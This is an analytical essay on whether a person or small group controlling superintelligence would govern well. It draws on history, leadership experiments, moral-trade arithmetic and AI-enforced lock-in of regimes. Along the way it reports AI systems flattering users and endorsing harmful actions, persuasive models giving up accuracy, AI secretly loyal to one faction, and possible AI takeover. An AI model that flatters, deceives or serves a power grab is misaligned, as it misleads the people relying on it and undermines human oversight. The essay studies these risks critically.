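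If a group ruled with AGI, the ability to change the AI's instructions or lock other members out would be the equivalent of Stalin's control over appointments. If only one member could do this, the rest would depend on his goodwill, and he would need no human police to get rid of them. A purge would be much harder if the AI accepted only joint orders, unless it was secretly loyal to one member.

Giving control to more people makes a terrible outcome less likely only if they decide together. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he once liked the idea of dividing the resources of space equally among everyone on Earth and letting each person build the society they want, because somebody would almost certainly build something excellent. But if bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones, he said, a single sadist among 8 billion people would probably make the whole outcome worse than nothing.

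## How a ruler with secure power would treat everyone else

Herd's larger disagreement with the pessimists is about how holding power changes people. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he argues that competing for power makes people worse, but that "secure power probably purifies". If he is right, a mildly decent person with permanent control of a superintelligence would treat everyone fairly well, and better over time. Most of the rulers in the worked example were mediocre, so it matters a lot whether secure power would change them.

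### The argument step by step

Herd begins with why past rulers did harm. They were afraid because any of them could lose power, and many who did also lost their lives and families. They lived with scarcity, so a king who wanted palaces and armies had to take labour and land from somebody. They were also badly informed, since their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems, because the AI would protect him, produce more than he could use and answer his questions truthfully.

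Herd thinks most people wish others more good than ill, and that their behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances. If so, a ruler with only slightly more goodwill than ill will would treat people well once doing so required almost no sacrifice and threatened nobody's safety. The ruler wouldn't have to work out how to help people, because he could tell the AI to do it.

Herd adds that the ruler would improve. He would have centuries to reflect, in conversation with the AI and with other people. Critics would call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and since they could not hurt him, he would probably ask the AI whether they had a point. Herd expects most people to end up near "libertarian utilitarianism", meaning that they would want others to be free and well off while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. Herd also thinks that most people would rather spend eternity as a hero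 than as a villain if both were equally easy.

Herd can make his argument without claiming that rulers would improve. When a commenter doubted that they would, he replied that he didn't expect anyone to change their values, and that the average person's existing values would produce good results if applied with great power and intelligence. This is easier to defend than the claim in his essay, but the ruler would then keep whatever prejudices he started with.

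### Why past rulers did harm

Herd claims that under dictatorships, famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, depending on how one counts deaths that rulers accepted as a side effect. One of his examples is the "Ryazan miracle". In 1959 a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production, and met the target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production for years.

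The claim fits Mao's China best. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter estimates that the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to transform the economy within a few years, caused at least 45 million premature deaths. He thinks at least 2.5 million of them were people tortured or beaten to death, which means about 17 times as many died in other ways. Some historians give lower totals. Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which Herd also mentions, helped insects multiply and worsened the harvests.

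But Mao's ignorance doesn't explain why the famine lasted so long. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter criticising the policy, and what it told him was close to the truth. Mao dismissed Peng and started a campaign against people who shared his doubts, and the famine got worse. Better information would have saved lives only if Mao had been willing to act on it.

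Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended the Soviet famine of the early 1930s. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, in *The Years of Hunger* (2004), estimate that it killed 5.5 to 6.5 million people, and argue that Stalin's policies caused it but that he did not intend it. Timothy Snyder argues that Stalin knowingly starved millions of people in Ukraine. The secret police also shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and more than 1.5 million prisoners died in the camps. Even if the whole famine was an error, it killed only a few times as many people as the shootings and camps did.

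Nazi Germany doesn't fit the claim. Snyder estimates that the Germans deliberately killed about 11 million noncombatants. In 1944, when Germany was losing the war and badly needed trains and workers, the Nazis and their Hungarian allies deported over 400,000 Jews from Hungary in about eight weeks, most of them to their deaths in Auschwitz. Greed and fear of enemies played a part in Nazi crimes, but the main cause was a belief about who deserved to live, which wealth and safety would not have removed.

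Herd's longest example is Russian serfdom in its last decades, which he says he learned about entirely by asking two AI models. In his account, nobles exploited their serfs mainly for money and treated them worst when they were close to ruin. The nobles did face financial pressure, and by 1859 they had mortgaged about two thirds of their serfs. But a century earlier, a court found Darya Saltykova, a rich widow under no threat, guilty of killing 38 of her serfs. Herd would say that such people are rare, which is probably true. But her serfs complained for years before the authorities investigated, and she could continue because nobody with power over her was listening to them.

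cousin_it draws a different lesson from history. He argues that subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler's power was more absolute and less accountable, and that the best test is to look at one ruler with two sets of subjects. Leopold II was king of Belgium, where he had to work with a constitution and a parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where his subjects had no say at all. His agents there took hostages, flogged people and killed them to make the rest collect rubber. Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), estimates that the population fell by about ten million, although there was no reliable census and the true figure is very uncertain.

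The comparison is valuable because Leopold's character was the same in both places. But he wanted the Congo's rubber, which gave him a reason to brutalise the Congolese that he lacked in Belgium. Herd attributes these crimes to greed, and says an AI-assisted ruler would have no need to take anything from anyone. Leopold's record is good evidence that accountability restrained him, but much weaker evidence of how he would have treated the Congolese if rubber had been free.

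cousin_it also points out that British India had repeated famines that killed millions, and that these stopped with independence. This is broadly right, as India has had no famine since 1947 on the scale of the one in Bengal in 1943, which killed roughly three million people. The economist Amartya Sen explained this by elections and a free press, which tell a government about hunger and also give it a reason to act. A superintelligence could tell a ruler everything about his subjects' lives, but he would still need a reason to care. Sen also pointed out that ordinary, chronic hunger went on killing large numbers of people in democratic India, so accountability is no guarantee of good treatment either.

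### Experiments on secure and threatened power

Several psychologists have compared leaders who might lose their position with leaders who could not. The results are some of the best evidence Herd has, although nobody can run an experiment on absolute power.

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments of this kind. In two of them, leaders directed a small group and decided how much to pay its members. The experimenter told some leaders that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed, and told others that they would stay in charge. In a comparison condition, everyone had equal authority. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how much they enjoyed having authority over people. The experimenter then casually mentioned that one member of the group was especially good at the task.

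Leaders who liked authority and might lose it treated a skilled group member as a threat. In one experiment, they had that person keep time instead of helping to build a puzzle. In another, they sent the skilled member away and kept an inept one. In a third, they kept the most useful clues to themselves. Leaders who liked authority just as much but could not lose it did none of these things. The bad behaviour also disappeared when the group was competing against another group.

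Later experiments found the same pattern. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes how insecure leaders limited the messages a talented subordinate could exchange with others, or put the person in a room alone. *On keeping your enemies close* (Mead and Maner, 2012) found that such leaders also wanted to stay near the people who threatened them. In one test, they placed their chair about 5 inches from the skilled subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches when nobody was in charge. Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may be more likely to corrupt people than absolute power, a view very close to Herd's.

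Insecurity also makes people less trusting. Rice Business' *Unstable leaders mistrust coworkers* describes studies by Mooijman in which people imagined being a vice president of sales at a mid-sized firm. Those who thought their power was unstable mistrusted their colleagues more. A field study of real managers had a similar result.

An important weakness of these experiments as support for Herd is that the secure leaders who helped the group had little to gain by harming it. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tested leaders who did have something to gain. They divided money between themselves and their followers, and could choose options that paid them more but reduced the group's total. In a first study with 478 people, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and more discretion. A second study, with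 240 people, followed leaders over time. The more honest ones behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

The followers in such a game can't take anything back from the leader, so fear of losing power can't explain this result. Herd could answer that money was scarce, since the leader's gain came out of other people's pay, and that superintelligence would make such trade-offs unimportant. Both sets of experiments would then fit the rule that leaders harm people when the leaders profit from it. Secure power would improve behaviour only if the ruler had no other reason to harm anyone.

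Some research suggests that power also changes how people see others, even if nobody threatens them. *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down* (Georgesen and Harris, 1998) combined earlier studies and found that people with more power judge others more harshly and themselves more favourably. *Holding onto power* (2006), by the same psychologists, assigned 242 participants to be bosses or employees, made some of the bosses insecure, and led some to expect poor work. Bosses with low expectations awarded their employees less potential prize money. The results were worst when those bosses were also insecure, but low expectations did harm by themselves. A ruler who felt safe could still come to think that his subjects deserved little.

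*Out of Control!?* reviews studies in which people who felt powerful empathised less with others and cared less about social norms. It also describes a newer view that power amplifies people's existing dispositions. If so, secure power would make kind people kinder and callous people more callous. Herd similarly explains that "purifying" a person's values means making them more coherent, which is very bad if those values are bad on balance. The ruler's original character would then matter more, so the selection of rulers would be more important than Herd's optimism suggests.

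Some evidence also supports the idea that feeling safe makes people kinder. *Can a One-Time Subtle Attachment Security Priming Impact Outcomes* reports that earlier research repeatedly found a link between helping others and attachment security, the sense that other people will be there when one needs them. A dictator's safety is different because it comes from controlling people, and he might never learn whether any of them would stand by him freely.

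The leaders in these experiments all had little at stake and knew researchers were studying them. The experiments support Herd on one fairly narrow point, that fear of losing power makes some leaders treat talented subordinates badly. They provide little evidence about how someone would rule for centuries over people who can neither help nor harm him.

### What a small share would buy

Herd responds to the worry about selfish rulers by arguing that generosity would be very cheap. The world economy produced about $117 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, or about $14,000 for each of roughly 8.2 billion people. If superintelligence made the economy a thousand times larger, 1% of it would be ten times the 2025 total. Sharing that 1% equally would give everyone about $140,000 a year and leave the ruler with 99%.

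| Size of the economy compared with 2025 | 1% of output | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $12 trillion | $1,400 |
| 100 times | $117 trillion | $14,000 |
| 1,000 times | $1,170 trillion | $140,000 |

The argument therefore depends on how much growth has already happened. If the economy were ten times its current size, a gift of 1% would be about $4 a day per person, which is too little to replace a lost wage. The figures also assume a constant population, but a much richer world might have many more people, and perhaps digital minds as well.

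*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar calculation about American billionaires. If their wealth doubled every three months for four years, it would grow roughly 70,000-fold, and 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. The post concludes that material poverty is not the main danger after AGI, even if only a few of the rich care about foreigners.

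These sums show what a ruler could afford to give, but what he would give depends on how much more he wants for himself. Suppose each doubling of his own wealth pleases him equally, and a doubling of everyone else's wealth matters to him 1% as much. His best choice is to give away about 1% of the economy, however large it is, so his subjects grow richer as he does. Now suppose instead that he wants as much as possible of something, such as monuments or conquered galaxies, and that the last one pleases him as much as the first. He then gives away only a fixed amount, however large the economy grows. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone, which suggests that he has in mind the first kind of ruler, or one whose wants run out completely, but a man who has just seized the world may not be like that.

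cousin_it rejects the idea that rulers would hand over 1%. He points to homelessness in rich countries today, which would be easy to prevent, and takes history as an upper limit on how good people are by nature. *Against the permanent underclass* also dismisses the hope that someone like Elon Musk will become so rich that he gives everyone a high income out of goodness. Herd replies that the scraps would be enormous in a world of extreme abundance. He has a point, since people who give away a small share of their income now would probably give a similar share if they were much richer. But most of what governments spend on the poor today comes from taxes, not gifts, and an absolute ruler would pay taxes to no one.

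A ruler who paid everyone $140,000 a year could still ban their religion or decide whether they may have children. cousin_it worries that even a ruler who wanted to do good to everyone could force his ideology on them, for example through conversion therapy for gay people. Herd thinks a future where traditional values are locked in and everyone is happy would be fairly good. People who put more weight on freedom would rate it much lower, so part of the disagreement is about values, which economic forecasts can't resolve.

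### People the ruler does not need

According to Kulveit and colleagues, rulers have a practical reason to look after their subjects because they need their subjects' work. A ruler whose AI did all the work would lose that reason. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* makes a similar argument about modern democracies, saying that they redistribute wealth partly because national power requires a strong economy. Herd sees an advantage too, because a ruler who didn't need people's work would have no reason to exploit anyone.

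cousin_it doubts that being unneeded would protect anyone, and points to Native Americans. The early United States had little need for their labour and wanted their land. The government forced the Cherokee and other nations to move west in the 1830s, and thousands of them died on the way. Herd cites the same history as a case of greed for resources, which he thinks would disappear once a ruler had all the resources he could want. That may be true in the end. In the early years, though, the ruler would have only the Earth, and billions of people would be living on land that he might want for power plants and factories.

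A bigger problem for Herd is that a ruler with more than enough for everybody might still prefer other company. cousin_it suggests that he could create new beings he liked better, or keep some existing people and discard the rest. Even if humans cost little to support, a ruler who wanted happy and admiring subjects could design creatures that were happier, more admiring and cheaper to support. Existing people would be safe only if he cared about them as individuals, and not just about having happy subjects.

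Most people seem to care in this way about at least some others. Herd notes that the powerful usually look after their children and pets, and that many give to charity. But pets are an uncomfortable comparison, because owners are often fond of their pets but also decide whether they may breed, and few owners feel any duty towards animals in general.

### Whether the ruler would improve

One commenter on the debate disputed the claim that rulers would become better people, arguing that comfort breeds complacency. The commenter thought moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings, which people seldom choose for themselves. Discontented people tend to try entertainment and shopping first, and work on themselves only when distraction stops helping. A superintelligence could give a ruler distractions that never stopped helping. The commenter compared the ruler to a three-year-old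 who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a challenge unless he requests one.

Herd thinks it unlikely that anyone would choose a dull or selfish future and then never change their mind. The commenter took this to mean that the ruler has some small chance each day of asking the AI to help him become wiser, so he eventually will. A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 does add up to about 97% over a century. But he might first make a request that prevents this, such as asking the AI to remove his doubts. If that is three times as likely on any given day, he has only a 25% chance of ever choosing wisdom, even if he lives forever. More time helps only if the ruler's mistakes are easier to undo than his improvements.

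Research on personality supports Herd only to a limited extent. He is right that people change more than is commonly thought. Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 92 long-term studies in 2006 and found that adults tend to become more conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between the ages of 20 and 40. Agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, changed clearly only in old age. Psychologists often attribute such changes to the demands of jobs, partners and children, most of which an absolute ruler could ignore. Rice Business' *Exit strategy*, an article about leaders who cling to their positions, also warns that people become more cynical about trust the longer they hold power. However, it describes leaders who have to fight to keep their positions, so Herd could reply that their power is not secure.

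Safety might not end the ruler's worries about status either. Another commenter observed that many people today are more or less physically safe but still anxious about what others think of them, and that a dictator might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd called this a good point but answered that such anxiety is much milder than the fear of being tortured after a coup, and that the easiest way to win approval is to give people what they want. A ruler could also order the AI to make everyone admire him, but Herd thinks forced admiration loses much of its appeal.

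*Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) partly supports this answer. In the experiment, 140 people watched either a film that aroused the desire for power or a nature documentary, and were then asked to share money with a stranger in need. Some gave in front of the experimenter and others in a sealed envelope. The desire for power could make people more generous, depending on whether someone was watching. A ruler who wanted to look good might be generous in public, but the same motive would give little protection to people whose suffering nobody saw or whose opinion he didn't value.

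The wish to dominate is harder to satisfy with wealth. It requires somebody to be lower down, so superintelligence can't make superiority abundant as it can food. In a related discussion, a commenter argued that regimes are often much crueller than any practical aim would require, and named Robespierre as a warning of what power can do to people. His case doesn't settle how a ruler with secure power would behave, because he had many real enemies, who executed him within about a year of his joining the government. Herd treats the desire for dominance as partly separate from goodness. He lists rulers who want adulation or active power among the risks, but thinks their interference would be a small drawback in an otherwise excellent world.

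In experiments by Maner and his colleagues, people who enjoyed authority behaved well when nobody could take it from them, which is somewhat reassuring. But they only had to direct a puzzle for an hour. Someone who enjoyed humiliating others had no opportunity to do so, and the questionnaire did not measure that trait.

The result of the worked example depends heavily on whether rulers change for the better or the worse. If a third of the mediocre rulers became good, the value of an early power grab would rise from 0.375 to 0.455. The value of the future without one would also rise, because some of the later rulers would improve too, but only from 0.3785 to about 0.405, so an early power grab would look clearly better. But if one in ten of the mediocre rulers became terrible, that would cancel almost all of the gain. Herd's case therefore holds only if good changes are several times as common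 as very bad ones, and no study of ordinary leaders can establish such a ratio.

### Whether the advice would be honest

Herd's ruler depends on an AI that tells him the truth, but cousin_it doubts that rulers would accept one. He argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and that a yes-man AI would let a ruler lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important, or even less real. His recent example is the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not restrict the government's use of its models. That dispute was about what the government may do with AI, not whether officials want to hear bad news, so Mao's treatment of Peng is a better example.

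Current AI systems do flatter their users, as Herd acknowledges. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The fault was fairly easy to notice because millions of people used the model and many of them complained, but a model that served only one ruler would not have those other users to report the problem.

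Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the problem more systematically in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

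Herd's argument relies on conversations with an AI making the ruler more self-critical and considerate, but these conversations made people less so. The models were far less capable than a superintelligence, and the effects came from short exchanges. Still, a little flattery had this effect even on participants who lacked absolute power and had good reason to get along with the people around them.

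Herd gives two reasons to think flattery from a superintelligence is less likely to mislead a ruler. First, an AI has to distinguish truth from wishful thinking to invent things and plan well, so he finds it almost contradictory that such a capable system would flatter by accident. Second, a ruler who asked for flattery would find it hard to forget having asked, whereas ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice it.

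The first reason shows only that a superintelligence would know the truth. It could know that a plan was cruel and still praise it, because its training had rewarded answers that people liked. OpenAI made this kind of mistake, and a more intelligent model would not by itself have prevented it. A developer who wanted honest AI would have to train it to be honest even when users preferred something else. The leader of an AI company who planned to seize power might do this, since he would need accurate advice to succeed. But the AI could advise him accurately on how to win and still flatter him about whether he deserved to.

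The second reason assumes that the ruler can recognise flattery. Most participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments either could not or didn't mind it. Herd admits in a footnote that leaders tend to collect sycophants, that people often avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this may lead a ruler to order his AI to flatter him. He presents this as a short-term danger, but it would last much longer if the ruler gave the order early and liked the result.

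Even a completely honest AI would have to choose which truths to mention. The commenter who worried about complacency noted that an AI could point out contradictions in the ruler's beliefs and invite him to resolve them, which might lead him to the values Herd expects. It could also tell him, correctly, that he would be happier if he took up Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. The people who trained the AI would have influenced which truths it mentioned, perhaps without thinking about it, and the ruler might never learn that the AI had made a choice.

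## Moral progress, trade and correction under one ruler

MacAskill's other two arguments against a power grab apply even to a decent ruler whose AI tells him the truth. He thinks a single ruler would not face the public argument through which moral views have improved. He also thinks people with different values can gain a great deal by trading with one another, and a ruler who controls everything has nobody to trade with. Both losses would be much worse if they were permanent.

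### Public argument

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill writes that moral progress often depends on open debate and on social pressure to justify one's views to people who disagree. A dictator would feel no such pressure and could choose never to hear an opposing view. By contrast, British campaigners against the slave trade could keep arguing after repeated defeats in Parliament, until they won in 1807, because the merchants and planters they attacked had no power to silence them.

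How much a dictatorship would lose here depends on whether argument caused the progress. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are not sure that it did. They point out that people today learned their values from the modern world, so history would look like progress to them whatever had happened. Liberal values may have spread largely by luck, and might not have done so if Germany had won the Second World War. They may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries copied one another to avoid wars and make trade easier. Values may also change under government pressure. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government pressed it heavily to do so, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. None of these causes would reliably improve anyone's values after AGI.

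Some groups also can't take part in the argument. Women and ethnic minorities won rights partly by organising and protesting, but animals can't do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain about how their owners treat them. Public debate has served such beings badly so far, but they would be worse off under a dictator, because only one person's opinion would count. Animals now at least have human advocates who can campaign for new laws.

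### Whether AI would ruin public debate anyway

Dai replied that the mechanisms behind moral progress would probably disappear even if nobody seized power. He expected AI-optimised persuasion to replace human debate and break whatever poorly understood process has let people make moral and philosophical progress. He agreed that decentralised power seems to have been better for moral progress in the past, but doubted that this would continue.

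Recent experiments give him some support. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an AI model that was already old by 2025. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which almost 77,000 people talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given instructions on how to argue. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is close to what Dai fears, because anyone competing for public opinion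 would have a reason to use those methods, and the public would then hear more falsehoods.

Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories each discuss their theory with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably improve people's reasoning quite a bit, although it could also make it worse. He and Moorhouse also take Dai's worry seriously, and suggest that some false ideas might be so catchy that most people who consider them adopt them and then can't give them up.

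If Dai is right, public debate in a world without a power grab is worth less than MacAskill assumes, so the gap between the two outcomes is smaller. But that doesn't favor the dictator, because his subjects would hear the same persuasive AI with nobody allowed to answer it, whereas people in a freer world could ask a rival model for the other side. The participants in these experiments had also agreed to talk to a model, which many people would not do in ordinary life.

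### Whether a ruler could find good values alone

Dai's second reply was that a ruler who cared about his own moral progress could use AI to create new ways of achieving it. He might order one set of AI systems to attack his views and another to defend them. Forethought expects that after AGI each person will be able to run billions of simulations of how they would think after millions of years of reflection, with different starting points and ways of reasoning. A ruler could use these simulations as well as anyone else could.

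Several people who read drafts of the Forethought essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and then wanting to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised that so many readers thought this, and they disagree. They doubt that careful reflection would lead most people to the same values, let alone the right ones.

People seem to agree about a lot today, mainly because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about people getting what they want will both support curing diseases. With far better technology, the first might want to fill the universe with beings in constant bliss who want hardly anything, and the second might find such a universe nearly worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set off from the same spot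 in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

AI advice would remove factual mistakes and obvious errors in reasoning, but people might still start from different values, choose different ways to reflect, or ignore the conclusions they reached. Politicians today pick advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, but rarely ask whether it is wrong. A ruler might likewise ask his AI how best to spread his religion without ever asking whether it is true. Many people might not want advice from the person they would become after a million years of thought, because that person would seem alien to them.

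MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that if there are objective moral facts (moral realism), the truth may be so strange that people learn it and still don't want to act on it. If there are no such facts, what is best depends on what each person would value after reflection, and there is little reason to expect two people to reach exactly the same values. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest and what sort of mind can have them. Small differences would matter a great deal if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue elsewhere, only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. Someone who thinks many futures would be about equally good can ignore most of this argument.

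Besides good intentions, Dai's wise ruler needs a lucky starting point and has to want the truth more than he wants to keep his current values. If the reflection became uncomfortable, nobody could make him continue, since he could switch off the critics he had set up. Someone who had just taken over the world because he was sure he knew best seems unlikely to meet these requirements, although a reluctant usurper might.

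### What trade adds

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely way to reach a very good future is for some people to find the right values and then bargain with everyone else. They hope that at least one person in a million would do so under good conditions. At that rate, there would be about 8,000 such people today, but a ruler chosen at random would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them.

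Moral trade is a voluntary exchange that at least one side makes to improve the world. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world is better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a larger example, in which some people want to reduce the suffering of wild animals and others want to preserve nature. If they fight and each has an even chance of complete victory, worth 100, each can expect 50. If they instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the nature lovers would miss least, each side might get about 60 for certain.

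After AGI, trades could include whole galaxies. Suppose there are two moral views, each with a 50% chance of being right. On the local view, 90% of the value comes from what happens in the Milky Way and 10% from everything else, perhaps because communities that stay near Earth matter most. The cosmic view reverses these percentages. Anything used for one view is worth nothing on the other, and control of all resources is worth 1 on either view.

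If a single ruler picks one of two views at random, the right view gets everything half the time and nothing otherwise, averaging 0.5. If supporters of each view control half of every resource and do not trade, the right view always gets 0.5. If they trade, supporters of the local view get the Milky Way, supporters of the cosmic view get the rest, and each view gets 0.9.

| Arrangement | Value if the local view is right | Value if the cosmic view is right | Average |
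|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler who holds the local view | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A ruler who holds the cosmic view | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal split without trade | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal split with trade | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Dividing power therefore does not by itself improve the average outcome, although it removes the risk of ending with nothing. The whole gain in the average comes from trade. A single ruler would need a 90% chance of holding the right view to do as well as divided power with trade.

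Even a small minority could do well by trading. Suppose believers in the local view control only a tenth of every resource, which is worth 0.1 to them. They could offer their tenth of the distant galaxies for the majority's nine tenths of the Milky Way. The majority would lose nothing, because what it gives up and what it gets are each worth 0.09 to it. The minority would end up with resources worth 0.9 to it. But a majority that bargained hard could keep almost all of the gain, so how much a minority gets depends on how the bargaining works. If a majority could ban whatever it disliked, the minority might get nothing.

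Rivalry between the two groups could also destroy part of what they have. If rivalry destroyed more than about 44% of the value, trade would lose its advantage, since 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. If each view got only 60% of its value from its favourite resource, trade would be worth 0.6, and a loss of about 17% would cancel the advantage.

### When trade fails

Trade works best between people who want different things. Believers in two rival gods may have more in common with each other than with an environmentalist, but they would have less to offer each other, because neither would accept half of the worship going to the wrong god. The same problem arises if both sides want as much as possible of every resource. Each side then gets about the share it started with, and the average stays at 0.5.

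Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic values, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people who always want more resources, since most other people would be satisfied with less. A world of many traders would then give altruists about ten times the share that a randomly chosen ruler would give them on average. The guess could easily be wrong, because people who are satisfied with modest wealth today might want galaxies once they could have them.

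Threats are a worse problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. If Alice carries out her threat, the damage could be far greater than the resources she spends on it, especially for someone who thinks suffering counts more than happiness. If suffering counts four times as much, using about 8% of all resources to carry out threats would reduce the value of trade from 0.9 to 0.5. If it counts ten times as much, less than 4% would be enough.

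A ruler with no rivals would have nobody to threaten him, which is an advantage of concentrated power. He might still cause suffering for his own reasons, such as sadism. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that different groups could agree on laws that reliably prevent threats, and they admit they have not studied the subject in depth. Researchers also avoid publishing much about it, because explaining how threats work could make them more likely. Competition could also lead to arms races and wars.

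### Whether a ruler could get the same gains

A ruler who was unsure of his own values could produce the best result in the example without a trading partner. He would use the Milky Way as the local view recommends and everything else as the cosmic view recommends, and so get 0.9 whichever view is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a small fraction of the universe would be enough to satisfy many moral views almost completely, so hedging this way could sacrifice very little. The argument from trade is therefore an argument against a confident ruler. People can bargain without doubting their own values, because each only has to want something the others have.

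Dai's third reply was that a ruler might still be able to trade acausally with distant civilisations. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other values because it expects the other to reason the same way and do likewise. For example, a ruler who held the local view might use some distant galaxies as the cosmic view recommends. He would expect civilisations beyond his reach that held the cosmic view to do something for the local view in return. Dai thinks the benefits could be vastly greater than those of ordinary trade, but worries that a competitive world might lose them because bad arguments would derail its philosophy.

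This reply relies on several uncertain assumptions: that the distant civilisations exist, that the ruler can predict them well enough, and that it makes sense to act on such predictions, which philosophers dispute. The ruler would also have to care what happens in places he will never see. People in a shared world could trade acausally too, so the argument favours a ruler only if he would handle the philosophy better than they would. MacAskill and Moorhouse list acausal trade among the strange questions that people will have to work hard to get right. This difficulty could support Dai's view, since a ruler could order as much work on the question as he liked, or weaken it, since nobody could tell him that he had got the answer wrong.

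### How AI could keep a regime in place

People living under past dictatorships could at least count on the dictator dying eventually. Within a month of Stalin's death, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could end this kind of correction by making it technically possible to preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

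In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill explains how this might work. A ruler writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. The ruler puts that AGI in charge of the army and the police, or designs all military and police AI to obey it. He stores copies of the AGI in many places, so no accident or attack can destroy them all. The AIs that carry out the work may change as they learn, so the system regularly reloads the original to check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the judges of the day.

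A founder might not die. Medicine could stop ageing, or he could train an AI to imitate him. MacAskill imagines Stalin making enough copies of himself to serve as every soldier, police officer and member of the Politburo. The ruler could also design new generations, digital and biological, to approve of him. Such a dictatorship would have little need for secret police, and almost everyone might be content with it.

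New technology and foreign rivals have also brought down many regimes. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and if its scientists had already discovered nearly everything, no new invention would surprise it. Superintelligent advisers would help it avoid blunders.

A regime could put all of this in place gradually. It might secure itself for only 10 years at first, then use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each of these periods. Its chance of surviving ten periods, which cover more than 10,000 years, is about 35%. But if the risk halves with each period, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Resistance could therefore become hopeless long before the regime looks permanent.

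This depends on AI reliably keeping the goals it was given. If it doesn't, the constitution could fail, but the result might be an AI takeover rather than a free society.

### Whether a ruler would bind himself

A constitution that AI enforced forever would also stop the ruler from changing his mind, which is a good reason for him not to write one. Herd's hope that a ruler would become wiser over the centuries depends on the ruler staying free to act on what he learns. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on his values, so a dictatorship wouldn't immediately settle the whole future.

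But a ruler can keep his own options open while closing everyone else's. He could train the AI to do whatever he wants at the time, and never promise his subjects anything. His subjects could not correct his mistakes, and he would correct them only if he noticed them and cared. If he never changed his mind, the result would be much the same as if he had bound himself. MacAskill prefers the term "path-dependence" to "lock-in" partly because "lock-in" suggests that nobody could change things, when the people in power may simply not want to.

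Some rulers would want to make their choices irreversible. A religious zealot might have an AI alter his brain so that no evidence could shake his faith. A ruler who feared that his own resolve might weaken, or that a fascist might replace him, could think it reckless to allow later changes. A ruler's fellow conspirators might also insist on a permanent agreement before trusting him with an army of robots.

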